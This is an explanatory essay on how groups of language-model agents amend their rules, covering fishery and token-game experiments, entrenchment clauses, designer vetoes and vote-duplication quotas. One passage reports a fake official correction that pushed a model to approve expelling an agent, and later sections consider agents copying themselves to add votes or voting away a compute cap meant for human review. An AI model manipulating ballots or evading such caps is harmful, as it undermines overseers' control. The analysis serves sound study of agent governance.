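In De CivAI, the platform introduced in *On the Democratic Society of LLM Agents*, agents face a coming flood and need to cooperate to build a dam. They have personalities, emotions and memories, and they propose, discuss and vote on policies. The researchers measured how agreeable the agents were and how much they favoured policies for building the dam, and found that the democratic process could significantly influence their willingness to cooperate. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, describes De CivAI as a legislature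 with a single branch and no adversarial testing. Because De CivAI's agents vote on the dam, the study doesn't show whether they would change the voting rule.

### Has anyone varied the quota alone?

No published experiment appears to have varied only the amendment quota in an agent society, which researchers would need to do to measure how much the quota protects a rule. The table compares the main designs, including Rehm's fishery and the token game in which Niranjani and colleagues gave self-governing agents a blank constitution, both from earlier sections.

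| Experiment | Who drafts changes | What it takes to pass one | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft village | The election manager | A vote, with no stated quota | The influencers' side, whether the text could change, the agents' modules |
| Emergence World | Any agent | 70% of all agents | The language model |
| Democracy-in-Silico | Nobody, for the charter | No procedure | The electoral system, the charter, the form of debate |
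| Token game | Any agent | A simple majority | The source of the constitution, the payoff from contributing |
| Fishery | Any agent | A simple majority, or one agent's decision | Whether agents could make laws, scarcity, reasoning, savings, the need for a vote |

*NomicLaw* also kept its voting method fixed, and its agents never had to live under the rules they wrote.

Two of these experiments come fairly close to testing a different voting threshold. No number of votes could change the frozen constitution in Minecraft, which kept tax payments where they were. At the other extreme, Rehm let one agent in the fishery enact laws without a majority. When the fishery could not feed everyone, the group lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving in six of 40 runs, compared with one of 40 under majority voting. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.062). A dictatorship changes who decides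 as well as how many agents have to agree, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. Neither experiment shows what would happen if a society of ten needed eight votes instead of six.

*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) compares voting rules directly, though not in an agent society. Three parties share an automated screening rule, and each knows things about its own cases that the others don't. They vote on edits to the rule. When two votes out of three were enough, an edit that harmed one party passed with the votes of the two it didn't affect. Two parties with opposite corrections could also each get theirs passed in turn, so the rule kept switching back and forth. Under unanimity, a party that was wrong blocked the correct edit in 32 of 200 randomly generated cases with unreliable data. Unanimity also failed to keep out a bad edit, which all three parties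 approved even though it broke as many cases as it fixed.

Another drawback of a veto was that one party could estimate another's private limit by proposing edits and watching how it voted. After nine attempts, the estimate was 37 and the true value was 38. In an agent society, an agent that can propose amendments without limit could likewise use failed ones to learn how far each opponent would go, and then draft one that barely passes.

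Akkil and colleagues have released their voting logs, but recounting those votes may not reveal the effects of a different quota. If voting closed at the sixth yes, the logs can't show whether a proposal would have received an eighth. Agents may also make different proposals when they know the quota is different, as they seem to have done in Ali's bargaining games.

A direct test would take many runs. In the earlier example of ten independent agents, a change passed 63% of the time with a quota of six and 38% of the time with a quota of seven. If each run produces one vote, researchers need about 60 runs at each quota for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing quotas of six and eight takes only about 14 runs at each, because a change passes just 17% of the time with a quota of eight. Running that many fifteen-day town simulations would be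 demanding, but it is feasible in a shorter game like the fishery, which Rehm ran 40 times in each main condition.

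## Do agents adopt the rules that would help them?

The theory of rule change assumes that voters back changes that benefit them. Two experiments from 2026 test this on language-model agents, which wrote their own rules and passed them by simple majority. In one, the agents drafted laws to remove members from a group that the environment could not feed, then rejected nearly all of those laws. In the other, nearly every group adopted penalties that nothing enforced, and none adopted a rule that members should punish each other at a loss to themselves.

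### A fishery that cannot feed everyone

In Rehm's fishery, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. After each round's catch, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. An agent that catches less than the seven tons it needs each round draws on its savings. If those don't cover the gap, it starves and leaves the game for good.

Rehm compared three settings that differ only in the lake's capacity. The group can take half of a full lake each round without shrinking the stock, so the capacity determines how many agents the lake can feed. The last two columns give the share of runs that reached round twelve without anyone starving.

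| Setting | Final capacity | Sustainable catch | Five agents need | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 56 | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Under duress, all five agents can survive if they save some of the larger early catches. Under fatal scarcity, saving fish is not enough to keep all five alive, and the sustainable catch of 28 tons feeds only four.

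Each percentage covers 40 runs, five on each of eight models. The agents without laws played the same game and could still talk to each other. Under abundance, self-government added nine successful runs, four of them from Claude Haiku 4.5, which had failed every time without laws. The gain is significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.211). This is suggestive evidence that writing laws helps when there is enough for everyone, but there is no sign that it helped when resources were short.

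Another fishery simulation partly supports the result under abundance. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues had agents propose and vote on a shared fishing norm in plain language. Groups lasted 27.1 rounds on average when they could vote but not learn from more successful members, and 16.2 rounds when they could do neither. The benefit depended heavily on the model. With voting alone, groups running on GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds, while those on the other models lasted 32.3.

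### Drafting a law and passing it

Across the three settings, Rehm's agents made 2,171 valid proposals and passed 531 of them. A proposal's chance of passing depended heavily on what the law would do.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
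| Removal that would happen only later, if at all | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The agents passed only six of the 366 proposed laws that would have removed a named member. Rehm concludes that the obstacle is ratification, not drafting, because the agents wrote laws that could have saved the group and then rejected them.

That conclusion needs qualifying, because the agents had good reason to reject many of these laws. More than two thirds came from the settings in which all five agents could survive. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 laws that named agents to remove would have expelled at least two, although a healthy lake could feed four. A group that had already overfished might have needed to lose more than one agent. Of the 27 laws that would have expelled a single agent, one passed.

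Still, the votes under fatal scarcity were rarely close. Agents supported a law 6% of the time when it would remove them and 18% of the time when it would spare them. At those rates, if the agents voted independently, a law removing one member would get the required three votes about 3% of the time. A quota of two would raise that to only 17%, so the majority requirement does not explain why most of these laws failed.

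The votes of the spared agents are harder to reconcile with the theory of unequal votes, in which three agents out of five exclude the other two whenever they gain from it. The fishery's agents had an even stronger reason to exclude others, since having fewer agents to feed meant a better chance of surviving, but they mostly declined to do so.

Agents often drafted these laws without knowing who would be removed. Of 701 laws that could remove members, 689 named nobody in their code. A typical one calculated how many agents the lake could feed and removed the rest by a general criterion. A test run before the vote then showed which agents the law would remove. In fatal-scarcity runs without extended reasoning, authors voted for their own removal laws 66% of the time when the test listed only other agents, and 19% of the time when it listed the author. Much of the gap between drafting and ratification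 therefore comes from what the agents knew at each stage.

One of the two named removals that passed under fatal scarcity produced an odd success, the only one among the 40 governed runs in that condition. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed keeping only as many members as the fish stock could support. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code sorted members by how long they had been in the game. The test named four of the five agents for removal, including the agent that proposed it. The law passed three to two, with all three yes votes coming from agents named for removal, and the one remaining agent fished alone until round twelve. Rehm's measure counts this as a success because nobody starved.

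### Two ways to get more survivors

Rehm tried two changes that raised survival under fatal scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%. One let the models reason at length before proposing and voting. The other gave the group a starting treasury of 100 units, which the agents could spend only by passing a law.

With extended reasoning, the share of all proposals that passed rose from 24% to 62%. The agents became much more willing to pass every main kind of law, including proposals to remove a named member, 13% of which now passed. In all eleven successful runs, the agents had reduced the membership.

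With the treasury, ten of the eleven successful runs kept all five members. The agents proposed far fewer removals and mostly passed laws to share out the reserve. Runs that reached the last round ended with an average of about four members when the agents had a treasury, compared with about two when they reasoned at length.

This fits voting theory fairly well. A law that shares out a reserve can help every voter, so it can pass without any agent voting to make itself worse off. A designer who wants agents to adopt a helpful rule may do better to reduce the losses of those it hurts than to lower the quota.

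### One agent deciding alone

If voting blocks useful laws, letting one agent enact them alone should help. In the fatal-scarcity test described earlier, the single ruler enacted all 32 removal laws proposed, but survival rose only from 2.5% to 15.0%, an increase that could be due to chance.

The test also changed how many laws each group proposed and passed. Groups under one ruler enacted 3.27 laws per run, slightly fewer than the 3.73 under majority rule and far fewer than the 10.62 with extended reasoning. They made 131 proposals in total, compared with 631. The software also did not allow the ruler to be removed, so the ruler never had to choose between its own survival and the group's.

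The model mattered at least as much. Qwen 3.5 122B produced four of the six successes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the other two. Three of the eight models never proposed a removal in this arm, so the power to enact one could not help them. Rehm suggests combining a single ruler with extended reasoning, which would help separate the effect of concentrated authority from the effect of a shortage of laws. A cleaner test of the quota would keep all five agents drafting and voting and change only how many yes votes a law needs.

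### The same law on different ballots

Removal laws that took effect later did better than immediate ones, but they may also have been better laws. To find out, Rehm put different versions of one law from a run to the vote. The law limited catches when fish were scarce and expelled any agent whose last catch and savings fell short of its needs.

In one version, the fish stock was already low enough to trigger the law, so the ballot listed the agent that would be removed. In another version, the law would take effect only if the stock later fell to ten tons. A test run of that version changed nothing, so the ballot listed no effects, although the ballot's summary still mentioned removal. Voters approved the immediate version on 8% of ballots and the deferred version on 55%.

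Each version had a harmless counterpart that raised the same agent's catch limit instead of expelling it. The counterpart won 60% approval when immediate and 63% when deferred. Expelling the agent therefore reduced support by 52 percentage points for the immediate law, but by only eight for the deferred one.

A follow-up separated the timing of the removal from the naming of the victim.

| | Victim not named | Victim named |
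|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal later | 55.0% | 33.0% |

A law's timing affected support more than whether the ballot named the agent at risk. Naming the agent mattered mainly when that agent was the voter. On deferred laws, it reduced support by 39 points when the voter was named and by about five points when another agent was named.

These percentages are shares of individual ballots, not of laws that a group passed, and they average over models that voted very differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the immediate version on none of 60 ballots and the deferred version on all 60. Five copies of it would reject the immediate version and pass the deferred one whatever the quota, so for some models the form of the ballot can matter more than the quota. GPT-5.4 Nano rejected both versions almost every time.

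Voters often noticed the removal. On ballots with a summary, two thirds of the reasons they gave for their votes on the deferred law mentioned it. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full code, that share rose to 80%. Support for the deferred law then fell from 74% to 35%, but support for the immediate law also fell, from 12% to 4%.

Preferring the deferred law is not necessarily a mistake, either. It removes nobody unless the stock collapses, which may never happen. In the runs, a removal followed 28 of the 31 laws passed with a named victim, but only 24 of the 66 passed without one. An old argument for voting on rules early, from Buchanan and Tullock, is that people can agree on a constitution partly because they don't know who will later lose under it. A deferred law puts agents in a roughly similar position, although the ballot listed each agent's last catch, so a careful reader could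 work out who was most at risk.

A separate experiment suggests that naming a victim is not always fatal to a law. Rehm wrote a simpler law that expelled one named agent at once, with an explanation of how many agents the lake could support. Voters approved expelling another agent on half of the ballots, averaged over the three settings. In the earlier test, they approved the immediate removal of another named agent only 14% of the time. (The simpler law's ballots included some with extended reasoning, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

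These voters' support for expelling another agent fell by 28 points when a note said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. It fell by only ten points when a note said that the expelled agent would not survive.

Whoever prepares the ballot therefore has some of an agenda setter's power, even without choosing which laws come to a vote. In an exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve an expulsion when fish were plentiful. The most effective message was a fake official correction that falsely claimed the lake couldn't support everyone and the victim had consented. Approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37.

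Better ballots would reduce the problem but probably not remove it. Adding a truthful line to the deferred law, saying whom it would expel if the stock fell far enough, cut support from 55% to 33%. A designer could have the software run every proposal under several possible futures and list the results, so that the ballot shows a law's effects even if its condition is false today.

### Rules found by trial and error

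The other experiment tests whether agents write better rules than designers can impose. The imposed rules came from an automated method of searching for constitutions, which Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) developed in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*.

In the search, a language model rewrites an existing constitution, and six agents then play a game under the new version. The program scores the result and tends to pick high-scoring constitutions for further rewriting. Three populations of ten constitutions develop separately, but every five rounds the best 20% of each population spread to a neighbouring one. After thirty rounds, the search keeps the best constitution found.

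The agents in this game gather wood, stone and gems on a small grid for two team building projects, and can attack or steal from each other. An overseer eliminates the lowest contributor every ten turns. Kumar and colleagues scored each society as

S = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict,

with a minimum of zero. Since four of the six agents must go, the maximum is 0.60.

The evolved constitution scored 0.556, compared with 0.332 for five rules written by Claude 4.5 Opus and 0.249 for three general principles (be helpful, harmless and honest). The evolved rules were much more specific. The top rule required an agent carrying a needed resource to deposit it immediately, while others allowed it to broadcast only when it found a rich cluster and to attack only if attacked. Messages and gifts made up 62% of actions under the general principles and 0.9% under the evolved rules.

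The comparison with Claude's rules is less fair than it looks. Kumar and colleagues report that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print describes the game without giving the scoring formula. Claude also had only one attempt, while the search tested its drafts in the game. The result is therefore better evidence that repeated testing improves rules than that models write weak ones.

### Rules written from a blank page

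Niranjani and colleagues compared evolved constitutions with rules that the agents wrote for themselves in a longer version of the grid game, the token game described earlier, and a trading game in which each agent had private goods and goals. All the agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Self-governing groups started with a blank constitution. Each member could propose up to two amendments before every vote, and the group then voted without debate. The table shows the average score over ten runs of each kind.

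| Game | No constitution | Rules the agents adopted | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Tokens | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |

The evolved rules clearly did best in the grid and token games. The agents' own rules did better than no rules in the token game. Their gain in the grid game was larger but could be due to chance, because scores there varied much more from run to run. Neither set of rules made a detectable difference to trading, where a good offer depends on what the other agent privately wants.

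The evolved rules for the token game are the fixed constitution described earlier, which required agents to contribute everything and punished anyone who gave less. This constitution went from best to worst when the multiplier on the common pool fell from 1.5 to 0.75. Its score hardly changed, so the score alone doesn't show how badly the rules suited the new game.

The reason is that the productivity score divides the agents' average wealth by what full contribution would have earned, so full contribution gets nearly the same score at any multiplier. An agent in a fully contributing group earns 15 tokens a round at a multiplier of 1.5, but only 7.5 at 0.75, which is less than the 10 it would earn if everyone kept their tokens. The agents still contributed almost everything, although no software forced them to. Agents can thus keep following an imposed rule after it has stopped helping them.

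### Did the agents refuse to punish?

No agent proposed costly punishment, in which one agent pays to reduce another's wealth. Niranjani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that groups are reluctant to authorise sanctions against their own members. They argue that this explains much of the gap between the agents' rules and the evolved ones.

The thirty self-governing runs are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because only the ten token-game runs offered an action designed for punishment. The trading game had none, and in the grid game agents could punish only by attacking or stealing. The published tally also classifies the rules groups adopted, so it is stronger evidence that no group passed a punishment rule than that no agent proposed one.

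In 29 of the 30 runs, the agents adopted rules with penalties, such as a cut in the resources of anyone who contributed too little. They wrote these rules as if the game would collect the penalties, but it didn't. An agent could contribute nothing and lose nothing, even under a rule that the system would automatically deduct 5% of its wealth.

The scores also suggest that agents punished each other without any rule telling them to. The paper's appendix lists no spending on punishment in any token game, but its other figures are hard to reconcile with that. At a multiplier of 1, the group gets back exactly what it puts into the pool, so contributions can't change its total wealth. Punishment can, because it takes one token from the punisher and three from the target.

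At that multiplier, groups with no constitution ended about 13% poorer than they would have been without punishment. Self-governing groups ended about 2.5% poorer, and groups under the evolved rules lost almost nothing. If punishment caused those losses, agents spent roughly 58 tokens a run on it with no constitution and 11 when they wrote their own rules. Spending that much would lower the overall scores by about as much as they fall short of what the formula gives without punishment.

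If so, the agents were willing to punish, and self-government made them punish less. They also had a selfish motive to punish, because the overseer eliminated the poorest agent every ten rounds, and spending one token to take three from a rival can push the rival into last place. A group whose members already use punishment this way may have good reason not to encourage more of it.

It is also unclear how much the evolved punishment rule helped. Nearly every agent contributed in full under the evolved constitution, so there was almost nobody to punish. The threat of punishment may have kept contributions high, or the instruction to contribute ten tokens may have been enough. Running the same constitution without the punishment rule would settle this, but Niranjani and colleagues don't report such a test.

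### Task, model or format?

The agents in the fishery drafted harsh sanctions but rejected them, while those in the token game settled for penalties that nobody could collect. The two experiments differ in too many ways for us to attribute this contrast to any one difference.

The task explains some of the difference. Removing an agent is an obvious remedy when a lake can feed only four, so it is not surprising that agents drafted removals. In the token game, punishment helps only if it makes others contribute, and the punisher pays for it. Human groups often need the threat of punishment because their contributions tend to fall over time. Language models may need it less. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that contributions by Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose over the rounds of a similar game. These were small, older models, so the finding may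 not apply to GPT-OSS-120B.

Models also differ in how readily they use sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) let agents choose each round between a group with rewards and punishments and a group with neither. The share choosing sanctions ranged from 28% for o1-mini to 100% for o3-mini at its medium reasoning setting. Every model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas human players in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded. A general reluctance to punish is therefore plausible, at least for models of that generation.

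The fishery results partly support this. Its two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, drafted no removal laws without extended reasoning, but with it they drafted 44 and passed 34. So a group's failure to propose a sanction may depend on how its model is run, and a test with a single model and setting, like the token game's, can't show what agents in general would do.

The format of the rules is probably at least as important. Whenever the fishery's agents could propose a law, their instructions listed what a law could change, including whether each agent was still in the game. A law could therefore remove an agent, and any law that passed would take effect. The token-game agents learned about punishment from the instructions for playing, but the prompt for proposing amendments didn't mention it. It contained a summary of how the group was doing and a request for changes to a written text.

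The model that searched for evolved rules had much more information and practice than the self-governing groups in the token game. Its instructions included the price and effect of punishment, an example of how an agent can gain by free-riding, and the exact scoring formula. It could also try a rule in a complete game before keeping it, whereas a self-governing group had only four votes during a single game. The gap between evolved and self-made rules therefore reflects these differences as well as the difference between imposing a rule and voting on it.

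Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same models in both games and letting the token-game agents write their rules as code. If the agents then wrote and passed working penalties, the rule format would be the main cause. If they wrote penalties but voted them down after a test showed who would be penalized, the token game would show the same gap between drafting and ratifying rules as the fishery.

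### The case for imposing rules

The evidence from the token game favours imposed rules as long as the game stays the same, because a search that can run many trial games finds rules that a group is unlikely to discover in four votes. Imposed rules are riskier when conditions may change, since the agents had no procedure for amending the evolved constitution when it began to harm them.

The fishery experiment provides less evidence about imposed rules, since Rehm compared groups that wrote laws with groups that had none. It does suggest that a rule for emergencies has a better chance of being accepted before the emergency, because if someone must lose, agents may reject any remedy once they can see who it is. The designers could impose such a rule at the start or have the agents vote on it then. All seven fatal-scarcity runs that first removed a member in rounds 0 to 2 avoided starvation,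 compared with one of six that waited until round 6 or later. This comparison is observational, and healthier groups may simply have acted sooner.

Designers may also prefer agents that refuse to expel each other, even if the group scores lower on survival. Members can have good reason to reject a rule that helps the group by the experimenter's measure.

Niranjani and colleagues propose, as a compromise, that designers start a group with evolved rules and let the agents amend them. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the token game offers a simple way to do it. At a multiplier of 0.75, repealing full contribution would raise each agent's earnings from 7.5 tokens a round to as much as 10, so the repeal should pass even if it requires a unanimous vote. At 1.5, the same repeal could cut earnings from 15 tokens to 10, so agents that foresee this should reject it under any quota above one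 vote. The experiment would have to remove the overseer first, because if agents only need to avoid being the poorest, their votes would depend on their rank rather than on what everyone earns. If agents still kept the rule at 0.75 or repealed it at 1.5, the problem would be how they judge rules, which changing the quota could not fix.

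## Can designers put a rule beyond the agents' vote?

Designers who let agents amend their rules may still want to keep a few of them fixed, such as a spending cap that keeps each day's work small enough for a person to review. They could keep a veto for themselves, control who gets a vote, build the cap into the software, or write into the rulebook that nobody may change it.

### A clause that forbids amendment

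Suppose Rule 1 caps computing time at 100 hours a day, Rule 2 forbids any amendment to Rule 1, and six of the ten agents can vote to change any other rule. Because Rule 2 doesn't protect itself, six agents can repeal it and then raise the cap without breaking any rule.

New Zealand's electoral law has the same gap. Changing the voting age takes three quarters of all members of parliament or a referendum, but a simple majority in parliament could repeal the section that requires this. The United States Constitution forbids taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, but it doesn't explicitly protect this clause either. The philosopher Peter Suber considers whether an ordinary amendment could remove the clause, so that a later one could take away the equal vote, in *Omnipotence and Immutability*, a chapter of a 1990 book on constitutional amendment. The wording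 doesn't settle this, because a court could decide that the clause implicitly protects itself.

New Mexico came close to testing whether a rule can be put beyond ordinary amendment. One section of the amendment article in its constitution allows only a constitutional convention to change a second section. According to Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*, the state's attorney general advised in 1970 that an ordinary amendment could repeal the first section. Attempts to repeal it in 1965, 1970 and 1971 all failed.

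Designers can protect Rule 2 by making it forbid amendments to itself as well. Courts have upheld self-protecting clauses that make a change harder without ruling it out. In New South Wales, abolishing the upper house of parliament required a referendum, and so did removing that requirement. When parliament tried to abolish the house without a referendum, the courts blocked it.

South Africa's founding constitution of 1909 protected voting rights in the Cape Province from racial restrictions. Removing the protection required a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together, as did changing the requirement itself. In 1952 the Supreme Court rejected an attempt to get round it with simple majorities. Suber adds that the government later reached two thirds without changing the clause, by packing parliament with its supporters.

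An eternity clause forbids certain changes altogether. Germany's constitution rules out amendments to some basic principles, including human dignity and democracy, although another article provides for replacing the whole constitution. The constitution of Honduras lists articles that nobody may reform, including the one that contains the list.

An eternity clause works only if someone with authority enforces it. The Czech Constitutional Court did so in 2009, when it struck down a constitutional act that called a one-off early election. In Emergence World, the enforcer would be the language model that reviews proposals and carries out those that pass. The clause would hold only if that model treated it as binding and refused to carry out a repeal.

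### Can a rule validly amend itself?

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that it can't. If Ross was right, the designers wouldn't need a protecting clause for the highest amendment rule, because no vote could validly change it. Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out the argument. Applied to ten agents who want to lower a quota from seven to six, it has three steps:

1. A change is valid if and only if at least seven agents vote for it.
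2. Seven agents have voted to replace seven with six.
3. Therefore, a change is valid if and only if at least six agents vote for it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, since a change with exactly six votes is invalid under one and valid under the other. A deduction from consistent premises can't be valid if its conclusion contradicts one of them. Ross held that a legal change is valid only if it can be validly deduced from existing law, so on his view the agents' amendment is invalid.

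One objection is that the two quotas never apply at the same time. Ross answered that the new quota gets all its authority from the old one, and that the deduction passing on this authority contains both statements, regardless of when each applies.

Ross also argued that a rule can't apply to itself without referring to itself, and that self-reference is meaningless. In "This statement is false", for example, nobody can work out which claim is supposed to be false. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that a clause such as "Nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" has a clear meaning, because it also refers to other things. Ross then narrowed his objection to sentences that refer only to themselves, so it no longer applied to ordinary amendment rules.

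Hart's reply doesn't answer the argument from contradiction. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, accepts that the contradiction is real but denies that it makes the amendment invalid. In 47 of the 50 American states, people have used an amendment procedure to change that same procedure, and no court has struck down such a change for contradicting itself. For Suber, a rule is law because people and officials accept it as law, not because it follows logically from an earlier rule.

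Software avoids the difficulty because a vote-counting program can compare the result with a stored quota of seven, then store six as the quota for the next vote. It never has to treat both numbers as the current quota. Designers therefore can't rely on logic to stop agents from changing an amendment rule.

If agents can pass any rule, can they pass one that they can never repeal? Hart distinguished "self-embracing" power, which can permanently limit itself, from "continuing" power, which can do anything except that. Suppose six agents out of ten raise the cap to 200 hours and then vote to make it unamendable. The second vote binds every later majority if the agents' power is self-embracing, but any six agents can later reverse it if their power is continuing. Continuing power seems better for an agent society because it lets the agents correct their own mistakes.

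### Nomic's "immutable" rules

Suber's game *Nomic*, in which players take turns proposing rule changes, puts these ideas into practice. It starts with 16 "immutable" rules and 13 mutable ones, and immutable rules override mutable ones when they conflict. Changing a mutable rule takes a unanimous vote at first, but only a simple majority after two rounds of turns. To change an immutable rule, players must always vote unanimously to make it mutable, then pass an ordinary amendment.

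The requirement for a unanimous vote is itself an immutable rule, so a majority can't repeal it and then change the rules it protects. New Zealand's law lacks this protection. Another immutable rule requires that some rule changes always remain possible, which gives the players something like continuing power.

No rule in the game Nomic is completely beyond change, including the rule that players must obey the rules. A German philosopher wrote to Suber that this rule should sit outside the game, where players could not change it. Suber disagreed, arguing that players who repeal it "deserve what they get". His argument is reasonable for a game, but less so for a society whose rules protect people outside it.

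Players can get around the immutable rules more easily by reinterpreting them than by amending them. When players disagree about what a rule means, the player who took the previous turn acts as judge, and only a unanimous vote of the others can overrule the judge. In a game of ten, a judge with one ally can therefore uphold a reading that the other eight reject, at least until the next turn, whereas changing the text would take all ten votes. The rule about judges is also mutable, so once simple majority applies, six players can change who judges. Gafni sees this weakness in two-level constitutions, where ordinary votes can leave a protected rule with no effect.

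### A veto for the designers

Suppose any change to the rules needs the votes of six of the ten agents and the designers' consent, which gives the designers a veto. Abolishing the veto is itself a rule change, so even a unanimous vote to abolish it fails unless the designers agree. This holds even if the agents always vote alike or plan many steps ahead. The veto must cover the amendment procedure and the voter roll as well as the cap, or the agents could remove the cap in two steps.

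This arrangement resembles quasi-dictatorship, one of the stable rules that Gafni found, except that the designers need the support of six agents instead of one. Only the veto is protected from the agents. Six agents and the designers can change the quota of six whenever they agree to.

A veto also restricts agenda control. The designers have to accept every step, so a coordinator can't lead them through a series of votes to a rule they like less than the one they started with. This assumes the designers judge each proposal correctly and don't accept a bad step in the hope of a better one later.

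However, a veto holder can only block changes. Suppose the designers discover that their reviewer can check only 60 hours of work a day. Lowering the cap from 100 takes six agents' votes, and if the agents want more computing time, the cap stays at 100. The veto also doesn't help when the effect of a rule changes without a vote. If faster processors double what agents can do in an hour, 100 hours of work becomes much harder to review, but the designers have no proposal to reject.

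One remedy is to change what happens when the two sides disagree. For example, the cap could fall to 50 hours at the end of each month unless six agents and the designers approve a higher figure. The designers could then get a lower cap by withholding approval, so the agents would have a reason to propose a figure the designers can accept. Similarly, Nomic's quota for mutable rules drops from unanimity to a simple majority unless the players amend it in time.

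A veto protects the designers' mistakes as well as their safeguards. If the designers underestimate the workload and set the cap too low, all ten agents can vote to raise it, but the cap will not change until the designers recognise the error.

To use a veto, designers have to read the proposals. The ten agents in Emergence World's Claude town made 58 in fifteen days, or about four a day, which one person could manage. At the same rate per agent, a thousand agents would make almost 400 a day. If a reviewer falls behind, no rule can change when silence counts as refusal, while counting silence as consent lets changes through unreviewed just when the agents are most active.

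### When agents can be copied

If agents can copy themselves and each copy gets a vote, they can add votes for their own side, as South Africa's government did, but without needing to find supporters. The designers can restrict who joins the voter roll. If some duplicates still get through, a higher quota can stop them from deciding the result.

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, work out how high the quota must be. ("Sybil" is a common term for a fake or duplicate identity.) Suppose that everyone votes and a fraction *f* of the votes comes from duplicates. In the worst case, every duplicate votes for a proposal that most genuine voters oppose. The genuine voters have a share 1 − *f* of the votes, so half of them have (1 − *f*) / 2. If a proposal gets more than

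*f* + (1 − *f*) / 2 = (1 + *f*) / 2

of all votes, more than half of the genuine voters must support it, even if every duplicate does too. With 100 votes, 20 of them from duplicates, a proposal needs more than 60. If it gets 61, at least 41 come from the 80 genuine voters.

The duplicates could also vote against a proposal that the genuine voters want. The table shows how much support the proposal then needs from genuine voters to reach the safe quota.

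| Share of votes from duplicates | Safe quota: more than | Share of genuine voters needed if all duplicates vote no |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | More than 50% |
| 10% | 55% | More than 61% |
| 20% | 60% | More than 75% |
| 30% | 65% | More than 93% |
| One third | 66.7% | Impossible |

When duplicates cast a third of the votes, the genuine voters have exactly two thirds. Passing a measure takes more than that, so even a unanimous genuine vote fails if all the duplicates oppose it. Two thirds is therefore the highest quota that this argument can justify. In a society of ten, a quota of seven works with up to three duplicates. With four, seven yes votes might include only half of the six genuine voters, and those six could never reach seven without a duplicate's vote.

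If the group is choosing a number, it can offset duplicのs' votes by adding imaginary votes for the status quo. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) extends this method to several kinds of decision. Suppose nine genuine agents want caps of 80, 90, 100 and so on up to 160 hours, and the group adopts the middle value, 120. Two duplicates that ask for 500 hours would raise the middle value to 130. If the present cap is 100 and the program adds two votes for it, the middle value returns to 120.

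Absent voters weaken the protection, because the duplicates may all turn up while genuine voters stay away. The safe quota then has to be a share of the whole roll, not of the votes cast. Let *f* now be the duplicates' share of the roll, and let *m* be the share that consists of genuine voters who don't vote. The genuine voters who do vote make up 1 − *f* − *m* of the roll. They can pass a proposal by themselves only if this exceeds (1 + *f*) / 2, which means that

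3*f* + 2*m* < 1.

With 10% duplicates, fewer than 35% of those on the roll can be absent, and with 20% duplicates, fewer than 20%. Meir and colleagues prove that no voting rule can do better in the worst case. If the absent voters are a random sample of the genuine ones, the condition relaxes to 3*f* + *m* < 1, where *f* is the share of duplicates and *m* the share absent, so a group with 20% duplicates could tolerate just under 40% absent. Agents that miss a vote because they are busy may not be a random sample, though, since the busiest agents could be the ones that most want a higher cap.

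Designers also need a good estimate of *f*, the share of voters who are duplicates. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters. If the designers set the quota for 20% duplicates and the true share is 40%, then in every hundred voters, the 40 duplicates and 21 of the 60 genuine voters can pass a proposal. If agents can keep making copies, any estimate will go out of date, so a high quota can't replace control over who joins the roll.

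Duplicates are also harder to define among AI agents than among people. Suppose ten agents run on one model but each has a different owner. If each owner deserves a vote, all ten agents are genuine and a simple majority is safe. If each model deserves a vote, nine are duplicates and the safe quota is more than 95%, so a proposal passes only if all ten vote for it. The choice between these definitions isn't mathematical, but it determines whether six agents can change a rule or a single agent can block every change. *AgentCity* links every agent to a responsible human owner, and designers could use a record of these links to count votes by owner.

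### Limits built into the software

A limit that the program enforces holds regardless of how the agents vote or how many there are, but it protects only what the program checks. In Rehm's fishery, a law can change catch limits, penalties, accounts, the treasury and membership, but not the majority rule, so the agents can't vote to replace that rule. If the program rejects a law, for example because it would create money from nothing, the agent that proposed it can try up to twice to repair it.

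The program also prevents a catch limit so low that it would force an agent into poverty. But it lets a majority expel the same agent, which also removes that agent from the game. Rehm had good reason to allow expulsion, since the experiment tested whether agents would sacrifice members. A designer who wanted to protect members from the majority would have to prevent both expulsion and catch limits that low.

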